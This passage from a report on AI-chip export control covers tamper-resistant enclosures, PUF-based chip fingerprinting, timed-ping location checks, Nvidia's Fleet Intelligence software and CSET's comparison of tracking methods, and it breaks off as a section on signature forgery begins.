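The enclosure need not destroy the accelerator when it detects tampering, and commercial security devices often respond less severely. Thales' *Tamper Protection* describes modules that lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the device. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* reports a prototype that learns to distinguish normal conditions from known attacks and responds in stages, which reduces false alarms. An accelerator that had only erased its key could go back to the manufacturer for inspection and a new key.

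In export control, however, the owner can't be the one who clears the alarm. A foreign regulator or the manufacturer would have to do it, so a datacenter in Malaysia might wait weeks for permission to use its own hardware. A chip that can be recovered is also worth more to a smuggler than one that is permanently disabled.

### Who makes and audits it

A buyer could reasonably fear that the enclosure contains a hidden off switch, and the government requiring it could fear a hidden weakness. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and letting each side take apart random samples to check them against the documents. Petrie and Aarne add that several manufacturers could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, with a majority vote among the processors settling any disagreement.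 This would also partly answer Ansari's objection that a lone guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

Makers of the strongest enclosures publish little about how they work, so an open design would depart from industry practice. Audits by rival states also have limits. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping with the design could introduce subtle physical weaknesses that the others would struggle to rule out.

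Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe devices that tap every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic, which auditors can later compare with the data itself. This design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The taps could work with accelerators that have no special protection, but they monitor a known site and can't track an accelerator that leaves the building.

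### Chips already sold

Most accelerators that smugglers can buy today have no such enclosure. Adding one later requires finding the chip and getting the owner's cooperation, so the method is weakest for chips that have already gone missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large datacenters gave the location of only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total.

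Petrie and Aarne estimate that if every new accelerator had an enclosure, the existing unprotected ones would be too slow for frontier AI within about four years. That estimate applies to developers who can buy each new generation as it comes out. Buyers in China who cannot do so legally would have reason to keep their smuggled H100s running longer, and unprotected chips would probably sell for more on the grey market once protected ones became standard.

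## Identifying a chip by its own physical variation

Even without a protective enclosure, an accelerator differs slightly from every other chip of its model because no factory can make two transistors exactly alike. *Arbiter PUF* (2025) lists variations in the transistors' length and width, the thickness of an insulating layer, and the concentration of added impurities. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns this variation into a number that can be recorded and checked later. An investigator could use the number to recognise a chip with no legible label, and a distant server could use it to check whether the right chip is replying.

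### Challenge, response and enrolment

The most widely available PUFs use SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. Each SRAM cell holds one bit. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on small differences between its transistors. A chip therefore starts up with nearly the same pattern of ones and zeros every time, and another chip of the same model starts up with a different pattern.

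Other PUFs rely on delay. An arbiter PUF, for example, sends a signal along two paths of identical design and records which copy arrives first. An input called the challenge selects the paths, and the output is called the response. Repeating this with many challenges gives a long string of bits.

At enrolment, ideally in the factory, the manufacturer sends the chip a set of challenges, reads each response several times to average out the noise, and stores the results in a database with the chip's serial number. To check the chip later, a verifier sends one of the stored challenges and counts how many bits of the new response differ from the record. The chip passes if the count is at or below a set limit.

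An SRAM PUF effectively has only one challenge, switching it on. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) classes it as a "weak" PUF because all its responses fit in memory. Anyone who has read its start-up pattern once can repeat it. A "strong" PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses, and the verifier can use a new challenge each time.

### Noise and the limit for a match

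The usual measure of disagreement is the fractional Hamming distance, the fraction of bits that differ between two readings. The *within-device distance* compares two readings of one device and should be close to zero. The *between-device distance* compares the responses of two devices to the same challenge and should be close to 50 percent, the average for two random strings of bits.

Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, enrolled 14 microcontrollers of each of two closely related models at 25 °C. Later readings at that temperature differed from the enrolled record by an average of 3.9 percent of bits for one model and 4.2 percent for the other. At 50 °C the averages rose to 5.4 and 7.7 percent, and the worst single reading differed by 11.4 percent. The noise depends on the difference from the enrolment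 temperature, so cooling the chips to 10 °C also increased it.

Suppose a response has 128 bits, two readings of the same chip disagree on 5 percent of them, and readings of two different chips disagree on 50 percent. On average the right chip then differs from its record in 6.4 bits and a wrong chip differs in 64. The verifier accepts 32 or fewer differing bits. If each bit varies independently, the number of differing bits follows a binomial distribution, which gives the two error rates:

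False match = Σ (k = 0 to 32) C(128, k) × 0.5^128 ≈ 6.4 × 10^−9

False rejection = Σ (k = 33 to 128) C(128, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(128 − k) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−15

Here C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 128 bits differ. A wrong chip passes about once in 156 million attempts, and the right chip fails about once in 220 trillion. The limit can be moved, but lowering it makes the check much less tolerant of noise:

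| | Limit of 24 bits | Limit of 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong chip passes | 1 in 4.4 trillion | 1 in 156 million |
| The right chip fails, 5 percent noise | 1 in 210 million | 1 in 220 trillion |
| The right chip fails, 10 percent noise | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| The right chip fails, 15 percent noise | 1 in 10 | 1 in 950 |

A false match once in 156 million attempts is rare enough when the verifier already knows which chip should be replying, since that takes only one comparison. Searching a whole register takes many more. If agents compared a seized, unlabelled chip with records of all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, there would be about a 12 percent chance that at least one wrong record matched. Longer responses easily solve this. With 256 bits and a limit of 64 mismatched bits, a wrong chip would pass only about once in 4 quadrillion attempts.

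Bits from a real PUF are less independent than this. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) identifies two practical problems with PUFs, noise and reduced effective entropy, which means that the bits are partly predictable. If 128 bits varied only as much as 64 independent ones, and a chip could still pass with up to a quarter of its bits mismatched, a wrong chip would pass about once in 26,000 attempts. The error rates of a real PUF therefore have to be measured on many chips.

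### Rebuilding a key or reading a fingerprint

A chip can derive a secret device key from its PUF response. At enrolment, it also stores "helper data", which lets it correct errors in later readings without revealing the response. Each time the chip needs the key, it reads the PUF again, corrects the noise and gets the same key. The key is not stored in the chip when the power is off, and the chip outputs only signatures. An attacker could still extract the key while the chip is running.

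Rebuilding a key requires correcting every wrong bit, while a comparison can tolerate some. Zeinzinger and colleagues tried rebuilding a key from 128-bit responses. When their software could correct up to five wrong bits, it rebuilt the secret at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. When it could correct up to eight, it worked at all three temperatures, but the helper data grew from 81 to 1,600 kibibytes, too much for a small microcontroller. They recommend conventional error-correcting codes, which need less memory.

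When a fingerprint is read from outside, the response leaves the chip and the verifier compares it with the record. The chip holds no secret that an attacker could steal, so security depends on the verifier's database staying private and on nobody without the chip being able to work out the right response in time. This kind of fingerprint can also come from hardware that wasn't designed as a PUF, if ordinary software can measure the variation.

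Chip designers can also build in PUFs to check a chip's integrity. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) is a US patent on measuring signals in the wires between chiplets, the smaller chips that make up a package. A change in those signals could reveal that someone had replaced or rewired a part.

### Earlier fingerprints of graphics processors

Accelerators of the same model vary measurably in performance. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, collected over 18,800 hours of data from five large computing centres. Performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent, even though the GPUs within each cluster were the same model. *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work in GPU clusters, reports that a slow GPU stays slow on different days and at different times of day. But thousands of chips can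 share the same overall speed, so a fingerprint has to combine many separate measurements.

The first attempt to find a PUF in GPUs used their memory. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read the start-up contents of the memory in 17 Nvidia GTX 295 devices. Repeated readings of one device differed by about 5 percent, and readings of different devices by 40 to 60 percent, close to the numbers in the worked example. However, a newer version of Nvidia's driver cleared most of the memory before programs could read it, and a newer card gave no usable data. Van Aubel and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were suppressing the start-up patterns. Clearing memory also keeps one program from reading data that another has left behind. They warned that anyone with full control of the machine could read a GPU's pattern and impersonate the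 device.

Main memory is another source of identifying variation. Başer and Yüksel (2026), in *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation*, obtained signatures from 112 ordinary DDR4 memory chips. Repeated signatures from the same chip overlapped by 89 to 95 percent, while signatures from different chips overlapped by 2 to 4 percent. Accelerators use a different type of memory, stacked next to the processor, so the result does not directly apply to them.

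Researchers who study online tracking have collected the most data on GPU fingerprints. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) describes a web page that times small drawing tasks on different parts of the visitor's GPU. In laboratory tests reported in an extended version (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026), the method picked the right machine from ten identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

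Results were much weaker outside the laboratory, with more than 2,500 volunteers' devices. After ten enrolment sessions per device, the nearest match was the right device only 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent by chance. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) did better by recording the order in which parts of the GPU reached a shared counter, identifying a device from a pool of 500 with 70 percent accuracy.

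### The test on 24 H200s

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), the main study of fingerprints for tracking accelerators, adapts that counter method. Tee and Happel presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Happel works at the enclosure start-up TamperSec.

Location checks that rely on a key inside the chip are vulnerable if someone copies the key. Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart call protection of this key the main security issue in on-chip location checks. Tee and Happel warn that a decoy could stay behind and answer the checks while the real chip moves elsewhere. They propose that the server recognise the chip by its behaviour instead, so there is no stored secret to copy.

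Before a sale, the manufacturer or another trusted party would run a fingerprinting program on each chip with many random numbers, called seeds, and record the resulting fingerprints. After the sale, a server would periodically send the chip an unused seed from the record, and the chip would run the program and return the fingerprint. The server would compare this fingerprint with the recorded one and time the reply to put an upper bound on its distance from the chip. Using each seed only once prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

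The program makes the GPU's processing blocks (132 in an H200) race to increase a shared counter. Each block records the value it reads, which shows its place in the race, and this order differs from chip to chip. The seed sets which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits before starting. After many rounds, the recorded values form a long list. Tee and Happel measure the distance between two lists by adding up the absolute differences between their entries, which serves the same purpose as counting differing bits.

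The experiment used 24 H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai. The program ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. The test was whether the enrolled run closest to each check run came from the same GPU.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95 percent confidence interval |
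|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8 percent | 97.3 to 99.5 percent |
| Better match of two runs | 100 percent | 98.5 to 100 percent |

A random guess would have been right about 4 percent of the time. The method also needed no machine learning, so anyone can see why two fingerprints match or don't. In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program for tenants who want to check what hardware a cloud provider has given them. The program measures how long each processing block takes to reach memory. On an Nvidia RTX 5090 under full load, the resulting map hardly changed in six hours. It also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but those are different products with different numbers of processing blocks, so the result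 does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model. The method could still expose a provider that charges for one model and supplies another, because the V100, H200 and B200 each showed a distinct memory layout.

### What 24 GPUs leave unknown

Despite the perfect score, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. At that rate, each round of checks in a datacenter with 10,000 accelerators would produce about 150 wrong results, each of which could look like a missing chip.

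Errors also become more likely as the pool grows, because more wrong records could match more closely than the right one. If each wrong GPU has the same chance of producing a closer match, the 1.2 percent error rate for single runs among 24 GPUs becomes about 23 percent among 500. This is a rough extrapolation, and Tee and Happel expect that larger pools would need more runs at enrolment and at each check. A location check can avoid the search by comparing the reply with only the expected chip's record. It then needs a fixed limit, as in the 128-bit example, and the published accuracy figures don't include a false-match rate for such a limit.

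The rented GPUs may also have been in different servers, with different software, clock settings or cooling, any of which could help tell the GPUs apart without being a permanent property of the chip. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish its detailed designs, so it is hard to say how much of a chip's fingerprint would stay the same in another server. Retesting the same 24 GPUs in new machines would help settle this.

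Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. The browser studies suggest that some of these will matter. On one set of ten Intel-based computers, Laor and colleagues' best accuracy was 93 percent, but it fell to 50.3 percent after the machines restarted. They found no effect from temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C, a much narrower range than an accelerator experiences between idling and full load. The RTX 5090 in Alpay and Alpay's six-hour test had a median temperature of 62 °C.

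Firmware and driver updates are a further risk, since a chip's behaviour depends partly on both. A driver update stopped Van Aubel and colleagues from reading the GTX 295's start-up memory. Laor and colleagues found that a model trained on one major version of Chrome was about 90 percent accurate on that version and about 60 percent on the next. Training on both versions restored the accuracy, so an operator might have to enrol every chip again after each important update. Enrolling a chip again in the owner's datacenter would be less trustworthy than the first enrolment at the factory.

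Enrolment would also be slow. Daily checks for five years need about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds each, fingerprinting each chip would take almost 12 hours before it left the factory. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

The program's 2.9-second duration is also a problem for timing the reply. A 1 percent variation would be 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back.

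### PUFs that researchers have modelled

"Unclonable" refers to the physical device, but a program that predicts the device's responses is in effect a clone. Since 2010, researchers have used machine learning to build such programs for several PUF designs. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) aims to determine how far different designs can resist this modelling. In 2018 designers proposed the interpose PUF, in which one circuit's output becomes part of another's input, but researchers later modelled that too, in work that *TroPUF* (2026) cites. Other designers combine several circuits and give each a different challenge, and *Designing Short-Stage CDC-XPUFs* (2024) tries to balance the added security with cost and reliability.

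These results concern small circuits with simple outputs, and a GPU has far more interacting parts. That might make a GPU harder to model, but it also makes its security harder to prove. Tee and Happel say that the protocol is safe only if nobody can simulate the GPU quickly enough or make the program run much faster, and that establishing this would take repeated attempts by outside testers to do either. A state trying to break the protocol could buy H200s and study them for years.

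They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an opponent who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check. Each secret program would have to run on every chip before sale, which would add to the factory time and give more people the chance to leak the program.

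## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and location by timed replies

Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to replace the secret key in ping-based location verification. This existing method times a chip's signed replies to servers in known places to calculate the farthest it could be from them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reportedly estimates location from reply times. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software.

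### How a reply limits distance

A check has five steps:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer when the signature arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public number on record for that chip.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

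The random number has to be new, or the owner could send back an old signature. The signature is needed because any computer can answer an ordinary ping. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies already use pings to check where their data is stored, and that the hard part is knowing whether a reply is correct. Scott Best of Rambus thinks authenticated connections can solve this problem. The timer runs on the server, so nobody has to trust the chip's own clock.

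Satellite positioning would be more precise. But people can fake GPS signals, and the signals often can't get through a datacenter's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in glass fibre. The measured time includes the journey in both directions, so

Maximum distance = 200 km per ms × reply time ÷ 2

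This comes to 100 km per millisecond of reply time, so a chip that replies in 2 ms is within 200 km of the server. Some radio links are faster than fibre and carry signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A limit that holds for any network is therefore 150 km per millisecond, or 300 km for the same reply.

An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up beyond this limit, and a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an area would be suspicious in itself if it were too large or might include hostile territory. The limit applies to whichever device holds the key, so it can't be used to locate the chip if somebody has copied the key out of it.

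| Reply time | Chip is at most | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 ms | 140 km away | Hanoi to the Chinese border |
| 2 ms | 200 km away | |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km away | Singapore to Hainan, China's southern island province |
| 170 ms | 17,000 km away | An ordinary reply time between Singapore and California |

A server in Singapore can rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland if a chip replies in less than about 20 ms, which a chip in a Malaysian datacenter can easily do. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under 1.4 ms to rule out China. A server in California could not rule out China for a chip in Singapore, because the reply time would only show that the chip is within 17,000 km, and all of China is well within that distance. The check therefore depends on having servers near the chips.

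### Several servers and slow networks

Two servers can narrow the area further. If they are 300 km apart and each gets a reply in 2 ms, the chip must be within 200 km of both. A circle of that radius around one server covers about 126,000 square kilometres, but the overlap of the two circles covers about 18,000, slightly less than the Malaysian state of Johor. Another server in a different direction would usually reduce the area again.

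Network delays have the opposite effect. An extra millisecond on each reply increases the radius of both circles to 300 km and their overlap to about 111,000 square kilometres, more than four-fifths the area of Peninsular Malaysia.

Real networks constantly add such delays. Cables follow roads and coastlines, traffic detours through exchange points, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip 100 km from the server might be 150 km away by cable, a round trip of 1.5 ms. Another 0.5 ms in the equipment brings the reply time to 2 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 200 km of the server.

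Because delays only lengthen a reply, the server can repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest result. Researchers have also proposed that the servers first ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance on the local network. They would then choose a curve that covers about 95 percent of those measurements. This narrows the area where the chip could be, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a physical limit, and about one measurement in 20 would place a chip closer than it really is.

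### From private demonstrations to a requirement

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had been privately demonstrating software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to the version of the story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, an Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, which usually get the country right but often miss the city. Nvidia confirmed the technology in a later version, The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

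Nvidia's announcement described the software as an optional service that monitors power use, temperature and errors to keep datacenters running well. It did not mention smuggling. The software became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

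Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored a bill that would require location checks, told the magazine that Nvidia had been more forthcoming in private. He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) contrasts his account with a March 2026 statement in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

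On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia now promoted the software as a way to fight smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to continue post-shipment verifications at customers' sites.

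The measures departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from Congress that week about how the company's most advanced chips had reached China. In 2025 he had said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

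Nvidia said over 100,000 datacenter GPUs were already covered. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, although that count includes other companies' chips. It is also well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 alone.

Nvidia left much of the requirement undefined. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists several things that the company had not announced:

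- when neoclouds must comply
- which generations of chip the requirement covers
- what happens to a company that declines
- whether BIS will receive data outside its audits

The requirement also covers only a narrow category of customer. Hao Global, the Texas company in the Houston case, bought its first H100 boards for a supposed user in the United States, so the requirement would not have applied. It also wouldn't apply to a trading company that buys servers to resell, because that isn't a neocloud. It would help more in a case like the one Grunewald and Fist retell, in which chips left a Malaysian datacenter after some weeks, provided the operator rented out computing power.

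Sellers have some reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would gladly promise to install the software if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new export rules would slow sales to honest customers who had already passed background checks.

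### What Fleet Intelligence reports

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to the description Nvidia (2026) published with the code, the agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, speed, memory use and errors, as well as data about the server's main processor, disks and network. It normally sends these readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent can't change the server's settings.

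The agent can also collect attestations, a process Nvidia explained in May 2026. The agent obtains measurements from each GPU, which signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values produced when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the customer asks. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with the expected firmware made the measurements, but it doesn't show where the GPU is.

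Only the two newest generations support attestation in Fleet Intelligence:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation | Cases involving these chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No | Houston |
| Ada Lovelace | L40 | Yes | No | |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No | Houston |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes | Taiwan |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes | |

This leaves out many of the chips that smugglers have been moving, as well as the H200, which the United States now allows Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025 the Nvidia official said the company was examining options for the older generations. Without attestation, Fleet Intelligence can still list an H100 and its serial number, but the listing depends on a program running on the owner's computer.

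Much of the location information also comes from the customer. Fleet Intelligence sorts machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a datacenter, state or country. Customers originally assigned machines to zones on the dashboard. The agent now supplies the zone, but the customer still chooses its name when setting up the agent, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page. If the customer leaves the name blank, the machine appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page.

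Nvidia's release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* versions 1.1 to 1.9 list data fields for machine and zone locations but don't mention timed replies, so the clearest public explanation of timing is still what an Nvidia official told Reuters before the release. Nvidia may be timing replies without documenting it, or it may have changed the design. If BIS sees a location in an audit that the customer entered, that location is not much better evidence than the address on an invoice.

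Customers control several other parts of the record. They can disconnect a server from the service, for example when they retire it. They choose how long Nvidia keeps their data. The default is 365 days, whereas US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. Since version 1.7, customers can also set the service to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a certain time. The service still includes removed machines in inventory reports and keeps a list of them, so this option would not by itself hide a missing server from an auditor who asked for those records.

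Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. With the signature, an auditor can be confident that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since. But the customer supplies the zone name, so a signed report can still contain a false one.

Version 1.3 fixed an error that had given several GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 machines the same serial number. An investigator would also expect to see duplicate numbers if someone had copied a real chip's identity, so a bug like this could start an unnecessary investigation.

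### The CSET comparison

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways of finding out where exported chips are. Feldgoise described the work in his interview with Tavenner. They reviewed five categories of method:

- Physical inspections.
- Mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends hardware in for examination.
- Video inspections.
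- Inventory management tools, which owners use to keep track of their equipment.
- Geolocation mechanisms, which use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or timed pings.

CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

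In the Supermicro case, an auditor allegedly received footage of replica servers, which might have looked much the same as footage of real ones. The case shows why security matters so much for video inspections.

Fleet Intelligence's place in CSET's categories depends on how it determines location. If it relies on names that customers enter, it is an inventory management tool, a category CSET judged insufficiently secure. If it times signed replies from the chip, it is a form of ping-based verification, which met all four criteria.

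The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

A server can ping 100,000 chips every day, making 36.5 million checks a year, without anyone travelling. BIS made at most about 1,500 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s.

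The result holds across many scenarios with a wide range of costs and smuggling rates, but these scenarios don't test the assumptions they all share. Ranking methods by chips found per dollar also doesn't show which would find the most chips in total, since a very cheap method can rank first even if it misses every chip that is switched off. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up suspicious results.

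CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times article that Voltgrid News cites. By the formula above, that accuracy requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond, which is possible only with a nearby server and very little delay along the way. Even then, the check could not reliably distinguish a datacenter in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore.

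Even a less accurate location would be useful. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters in May 2025 (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that the method would give a general, country-level location, which was far more than BIS had. He said BIS could then separate the chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help inspectors. Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of 100,000 exported accelerators, and those chips do not answer. The other 99,000 are where they should be, but 4,000 of them are offline. An inspector who picks serial numbers at random from the full list needs 299 picks for a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one smuggled chip. If she picks only from the 5,000 chips that did not answer, she needs 14.

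The servers seem inexpensive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1,000,000. This is less than 2 percent of BIS's enforcement budget for 2024. For the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, it would be at most $10 per GPU, compared with a price of $25,000 or more. Investigating the alerts would presumably cost much more than running the servers.

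CSET's researchers say pings would help BIS mainly by giving investigators leads on chips outside their intended locations and by making smugglers spend money to avoid the checks. Feldgoise expects these costs to deter some smuggling but thinks it is impossible to know how much. Avellar similarly argues that a check that can be evaded can still be valuable, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

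### Chips that don't answer

A chip has to be switched on and connected to answer a ping, so the method can't locate accelerators that are in warehouses, in transit or awaiting repair. This would have been a serious gap in the Supermicro case, because storage would have explained why none of Company-1's chips replied.

A smuggled accelerator in a private Chinese datacenter will never reply, since its new owner has no reason to connect it. The missing reply is then the evidence of diversion, and the registered buyer has to explain it. This works only if the rules specify how soon after delivery a chip must first reply and how long it may go without replying. Nvidia has not announced any such deadline for neoclouds.

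Repairs alone will keep some chips silent. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year and each is out of service for two weeks, a site with 10,000 accelerators will have about 19 silent at any time. An operator could lose 20 chips without attracting much attention, though the same ones would have to stay silent month after month. Losing 2,000 would be obvious at once.

Some datacenters stay disconnected from the internet, usually to protect sensitive work. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode that saves its readings to files, but an auditor can't use those files to time a reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites. Even connected datacenters usually have firewalls that block pings from outside, so the owner has to allow the pings.

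A government can stop chips from replying on a much larger scale. It controls the networks in its territory, so it can block traffic to the verifier's servers. It can also order companies not to install the software or refuse to host servers close enough for accurate timing. None of this requires breaking the cryptography. The verifier would learn that the government was obstructing the checks, but would not know where any particular chip was.

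A reply time also doesn't show who is renting a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection to location tracking in general.

### China's suspicion of back doors

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to meet American limits on sales to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and could be shut down remotely. These two abilities are technically separate. A location check requires the chip to sign a number and send it back, while a remote shutdown requires it to carry out an outside command.

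Nvidia denied both, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in a reply quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. When it announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. It also stressed that customers would install the software by choice, that the agent could only read data, and that its source code would be public.

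The regulator had some basis for linking the two ideas, because American proposals discuss both. IAPS suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, but only after manufacturers had added separate governance mechanisms to the chips. The flexHEG plan also includes a way to disable accelerators. Neither proposal is evidence that Nvidia has built such a mechanism into the H20.

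Critics in the United States have a different worry, that security mechanisms required by law would give attackers a new target, as Mark Dalton argues in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without making its products less secure. Both can be right, because a careful design can keep the added risk small but not eliminate it, and a flaw in a mandatory feature would affect every customer at once.

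The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that confirming that a chip is still within 50 miles of its declared site would reveal much less than the monitoring Nvidia already sells. Datacenter operators track the power use of every GPU, and patterns in that data could reveal when a company is training a model. Under the bill the group supports, companies would keep the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

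This defence works well for a simple timed ping, but less well for Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia both kinds of information. A foreign government could reasonably object to an American company receiving continuous data on how busy the country's datacenters are, even if it accepted that the chips had no off switch.

Publishing the agent's code lets anyone check what the agent collects and where it sends the data. It does not let them inspect what happens on Nvidia's servers or the GPU's firmware, where a hidden shutdown command would more likely be.

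Nvidia's assurance that the software is optional no longer holds for neoclouds outside the United States. Taken literally, the new requirement covers Chinese companies that rent out H200s bought with American approval, and Nvidia has not announced an exception for them. If Nvidia enforces the requirement in China, it will have to ask customers there to install software that reports to Nvidia, which a Chinese regulator has accused of hiding trackers in its chips.

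## How far a signed report can be trusted against a state

Nvidia's daily attestation check and a location check based on timed replies both depend on a signature that only one chip should be able to make. Anyone who can forge that signature can pass the check without the chip. No published diversion case involves a forged signature, because shell companies, false declarations and moved stickers have been enough. A government has more means to attempt a forgery, and will have more reason to if checks become common.

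### What has to be true

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how its chips prove their identity. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the rest for the H100 from experiments, patents and open-source drivers. The process has five steps:

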